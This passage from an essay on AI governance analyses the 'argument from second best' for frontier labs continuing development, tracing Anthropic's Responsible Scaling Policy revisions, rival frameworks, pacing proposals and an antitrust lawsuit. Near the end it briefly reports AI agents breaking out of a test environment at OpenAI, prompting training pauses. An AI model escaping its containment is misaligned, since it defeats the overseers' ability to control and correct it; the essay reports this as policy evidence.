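The developer has to answer these questions again for each new system, and separately for training it, using it internally and releasing it. For instance, a rival's progress might justify building a model for safety research but not selling it to the public.

A developer that meets all these conditions may continue, but whether it must depends on a dispute about lesser-evil justifications. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer defend the common view that such a justification usually adds a permissible option without removing any. The philosopher Helen Frowe argues that people who have one must almost always act on it. If Gordon-Solmon and Pummer are right, step 4 permits a developer to continue but doesn't require it to, so a developer that refuses to endanger people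 may drop out even though staying would reduce total risk.

### Duties that remain

A developer is justified in departing from full restraint only as far as its rival's conduct makes necessary. It should keep adding restraint until more would raise total risk, starting with measures that give rivals little or no advantage, such as improving its security and doing safety research that others can use. If its lead grows, it can exercise more restraint than before and should give up part of the lead to do so.

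A company that justifies its work as the lesser evil also has to be honest about its reasons. It can't tell customers that its system is safe, because a safe system wouldn't need that justification. It should publish its estimate of the risk it imposes and say which decisions it made for safety and which for profit. Carlsmith wrote publicly that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe enough. A reader replied that people should ask Anthropic's policy team whether it agreed and whether it planned to tell lawmakers so. Voters and lawmakers can't decide whether to accept a risk if they hear about it only from individual employees.

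A developer that departs from full restraint must work towards a common rule, because its justification for departing depends on there being no better option. Carlsmith suggests that the law should forbid companies from taking the next dangerous step until a neutral body has certified that they meet clear safety standards. He would expect their safety evidence to be at least as detailed as what governments require for nuclear power or commercial flight. A developer may reasonably object to a badly written rule, but if it tries to block every workable one, it helps create the lack of better options that it uses as an excuse.

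When rivals comply, the developer has to return to full restraint. Carlsmith illustrates why with two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country wins, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither races. The first country therefore reduces the risk by 10 percentage points if it wins while the rival is racing, but would increase it by 40 points if it carried on after the rival had stopped.

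A developer that departs from full restraint should prepare to return to it. It should say in advance what would count as compliance by its rivals and who would check it, and avoid debts and contracts that would bankrupt it if it returned. If only some rivals comply, it should work out how far it can restrain itself before the others make further restraint harmful, and go that far.

Sometimes the developer should stop even if its rivals don't. Suppose that in Carlsmith's example, building superintelligence first doesn't prevent the rival from building it too, and that the risks from the two systems are independent. If both countries build it, humanity survives only if both systems are safe, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The risk of extinction is 80%, compared with 60% if the first country drops out. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out alone. It could then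 campaign for a common rule, or do safety research and publish the results.

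## How AI companies have used the argument since 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, left almost no room for the argument from second best. The company committed not to build or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards, a pledge it later described as the first of its kind. If its safeguards fell behind its models, it would have to pause, whatever its rivals were doing. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

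Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It would also have to admit how high that risk was and urge the US government to regulate. Anthropic was arguing that keeping its safeguards would be futile in that case, and did not yet say that keeping them would make the world less safe.

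### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic warned that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own.

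The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is widest for AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that every developer of such a system make a strong argument that even a leading state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and public reports on the results.

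In an announcement on the same day, Anthropic (2026) explained what it had hoped for in 2023. Other companies would copy the policy, and each new danger threshold would produce evidence to persuade governments. By the time the most demanding safeguards became necessary, governments would help to provide them. The first hope partly came true, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic gave three reasons why the rest had failed:

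- **Ambiguous evidence.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- **Politics.** The US government had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety.
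- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The third reason explains why Anthropic might be unable to build the safeguards, but not why it couldn't pause until it had them. The 2023 policy already required the company to stop if it lacked the safeguards, and a company can halt its own training runs. Anthropic's case therefore depends on the claim that pausing alone would do harm. It described how this would happen, but neither the policy nor the announcement estimates how much rivals would gain or how much more dangerous their systems are.

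Anthropic's reported success is also evidence against assuming that rivals ignore a lone developer, because they voluntarily copied its promise. But Anthropic says it could meet the safeguards of that period at reasonable cost, so the episode is weak evidence about whether rivals would copy an expensive pause.

### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors:

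| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | It will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk | It will match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it can |
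| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

The first promise is to burn a lead, in Carlsmith's terms, and the second is conditional restraint. Neither applies when a careful developer has careless rivals close behind, which is the situation the argument from second best is about. Both also put the burden of proof on those who favor delay, because neither applies if nobody can tell how far behind the competitors are or how safe their systems are.

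In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This is weaker than a promise, but it isn't meaningless, because the six-week delay in November seems to be such a case.

Anthropic has also changed what "highly capable" means. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.4 dates from July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's website. Its definition is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI to progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and with further acceleration likely. If normal progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, twice the rate would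 be 81-fold. Anthropic doesn't count cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it by as much, so the promises could take effect later than if it did.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document dated one day earlier says Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have met it, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

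So Anthropic may now be close to meeting the first condition for the first promise, but it probably doesn't meet the second condition, since Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second promise requires good evidence about every relevant competitor, and one careless competitor would release Anthropic from it. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be only about one in three.

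### Anthropic's rules for citing its rivals

Anthropic also made rules for its own use of the argument. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Suppose it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies continuing partly by pointing to other developers. The report must then cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
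- how that comparison affected its judgment
- any benefits of continuing, including for safety research
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board.

These rules require much of the evidence that a developer owes the public, but they do not require a forecast of how rivals would respond to a pause. They apply to an argument that Anthropic defines in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". "Unavoidably" implies that those risks are fixed, although rivals choose to create them and a pause might influence that choice. The definition also describes an argument from futility, because it concerns how little Anthropic adds to the total risk. Anthropic could therefore follow its rules without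 showing that a pause would do harm, which is the claim it used to justify dropping the 2023 promise.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written exceptions of their own. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

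Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, so whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

Both clauses rely on futility and concern safeguards, so neither company was claiming that a pause would do harm. OpenAI's is stricter because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Google DeepMind left itself free to act on what it expected its rivals to do. Even OpenAI's conditions would let the most careless company set the standard for the rest if the others kept their safeguards just above that company's.

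### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Some critics said Anthropic had abandoned its promise. The company replied that it was restructuring the policy openly, before its models reached levels at which it could not meet the requirements alone. It could have kept the old wording and defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

GovAI largely accepted this defence, concluding that being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company wouldn't keep. It valued the new reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They may do so if they modelled those commitments on Anthropic's 2023 promise.

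The defence shows that Anthropic did not deceive anyone in February, but not that it kept its word. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected to face that situation. People who relied on the promise have a fair complaint. Amodei says that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice.

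Amodei uses such recruits to explain what he calls the Race to the Top. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He argues that one company can make the whole industry safer this way. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, isn't persuaded. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and that it draws its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, which makes this a bad trade. He also points out that a company can influence others from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, adding only that the influence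 is weaker. A company that stays in front for the sake of its influence therefore has to justify that choice by the influence it would lose as a close second, which is much less than it would lose by leaving the field.

### From lone promises to joint limits

After February, the companies' public statements moved towards calling for restraint that would bind everyone. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that AI was advancing so fast that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices were no longer enough. By then, Anthropic was reporting that AI had begun to help build its successors. The employees' statement on pacing AI development followed in July.

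Amodei's September essay turned this into a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to taking the first step on its own, but the other two depend on other companies and on governments.

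The essay also shows that Amodei had another objection to a pause besides rivals. He thought calls for one in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. This fits Gan's calculation that the value of a pause depends on what the developer learns during it.

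OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). One developer's unilateral step had led its closest rival to follow within hours, though the step slowed neither company much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that the company calling for a slower race was winning it.

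On 29 September the companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither measure limits how fast a company can develop AI, but auditors could make a later limit easier to enforce. A company also loses little by hiring auditors if its rivals must hire them too.

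Two proposals for such limits followed on 30 November. Amodei suggested a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei described two ways to slow development. A government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of new models until they had matching safeguards. He preferred the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

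Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

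Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He had said in February that stopping would help nobody, but now he published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on a measure. However, he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This would be a kind of leakage within each company, towards training that the rule doesn't measure.

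Some critics think these steps are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Anthropic's new 14-day waiting period. He imagines that only six more generations of models separate today's from extremely powerful AI once self-improvement takes off. The waits would then add up to 84 days.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland and Amodei both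 accept that rivals' conduct matters, but unlike Amodei, Lifland would test whether China will cooperate before treating its refusal as a fact.

### Why an agreed pause raises an antitrust question

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so this section doesn't apply. If several companies agree to slow down, their customers may get worse products than competition would have produced.

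On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat the essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

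According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the slowdown reduces the value of AI subscriptions. They don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

If courts accept this reasoning, the law will discourage the steps between one company pausing alone and a rule that applies to all of them. A company that promises to pause if its rivals promise the same is inviting them to agree, but such promises are useful because they don't require any company to hold back alone. Companies would face less legal risk if each adopted measures independently, as Anthropic did with its evaluators, or if they all lobbied for a law.

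The dispute is a problem of second best. Competition benefits customers when products harm nobody else, but AI systems put outsiders at risk. In the earlier example of the polluting monopolist, breaking up the monopoly without taxing pollution left people worse off. A slower AI race might likewise benefit society even if it harmed subscribers. But an agreement to slow down might also be an ordinary cartel with a plausible justification, and we can't determine which from the theorem alone.

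Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. An exemption would be easiest to justify for sharing test results and accident reports, which need not affect what customers can buy. Agreements about development speed or release dates need more supervision, because companies could use them to protect their profits. In either case, antitrust law gives a company no excuse for opposing legislation that would bind all companies.

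### Four questions for three companies

The three companies' positions differ more than their shared support for a slowdown suggests:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it call lone restraint futile or harmful? | Futile in 2024, potentially harmful since February 2026 | Its 2025 framework implies that strong safeguards may be futile | Its 2025 framework implies that safeguards are futile unless others adopt them |
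| What evidence does it offer or require? | An explanation of how harm could arise, and comparisons with rivals in some Risk Reports | Confirmation that a rival has released a dangerous system | Its framework requires none |
| What would change its position? | A clear lead, safe competitors, or a belief that nobody can build AI safely | Adequate safeguards would justify going further; a loss of human control would not be worth it | A pause by every competitor, according to Hassabis |
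| Which intermediate steps does it accept? | Short delays, embedded evaluators, legal limits on pace | Pauses after accidents, embedded evaluators, agreed limits on capability | Work with Anthropic and OpenAI on coordination |

None of the three companies has published an estimate of how much more dangerous the world would become if that company alone stopped for a given number of months. Anthropic needs one most because it makes the strongest claim. It is also the only one of the three whose written rules require it to justify continuing when it relies on a comparison with its rivals.

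Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible stands out in the table because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. It is consistent with the argument from second best, because building a system before a rival does protects nobody if the two systems would be about equally dangerous. But outsiders can't easily check what a company's leaders believe. Anthropic could instead name a test result, or a level of estimated risk, at which it would stop.

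The companies' conduct is also evidence of what they believe. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke out of a test environment in July, and Fortune reported in September that it was pausing again after another escape. Anthropic delayed a training run in November, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Neither company waited for an agreement, so neither can believe that every lone pause does more harm than good. They have not said how long a pause can last before it becomes harmful. Anthropic could do so soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.
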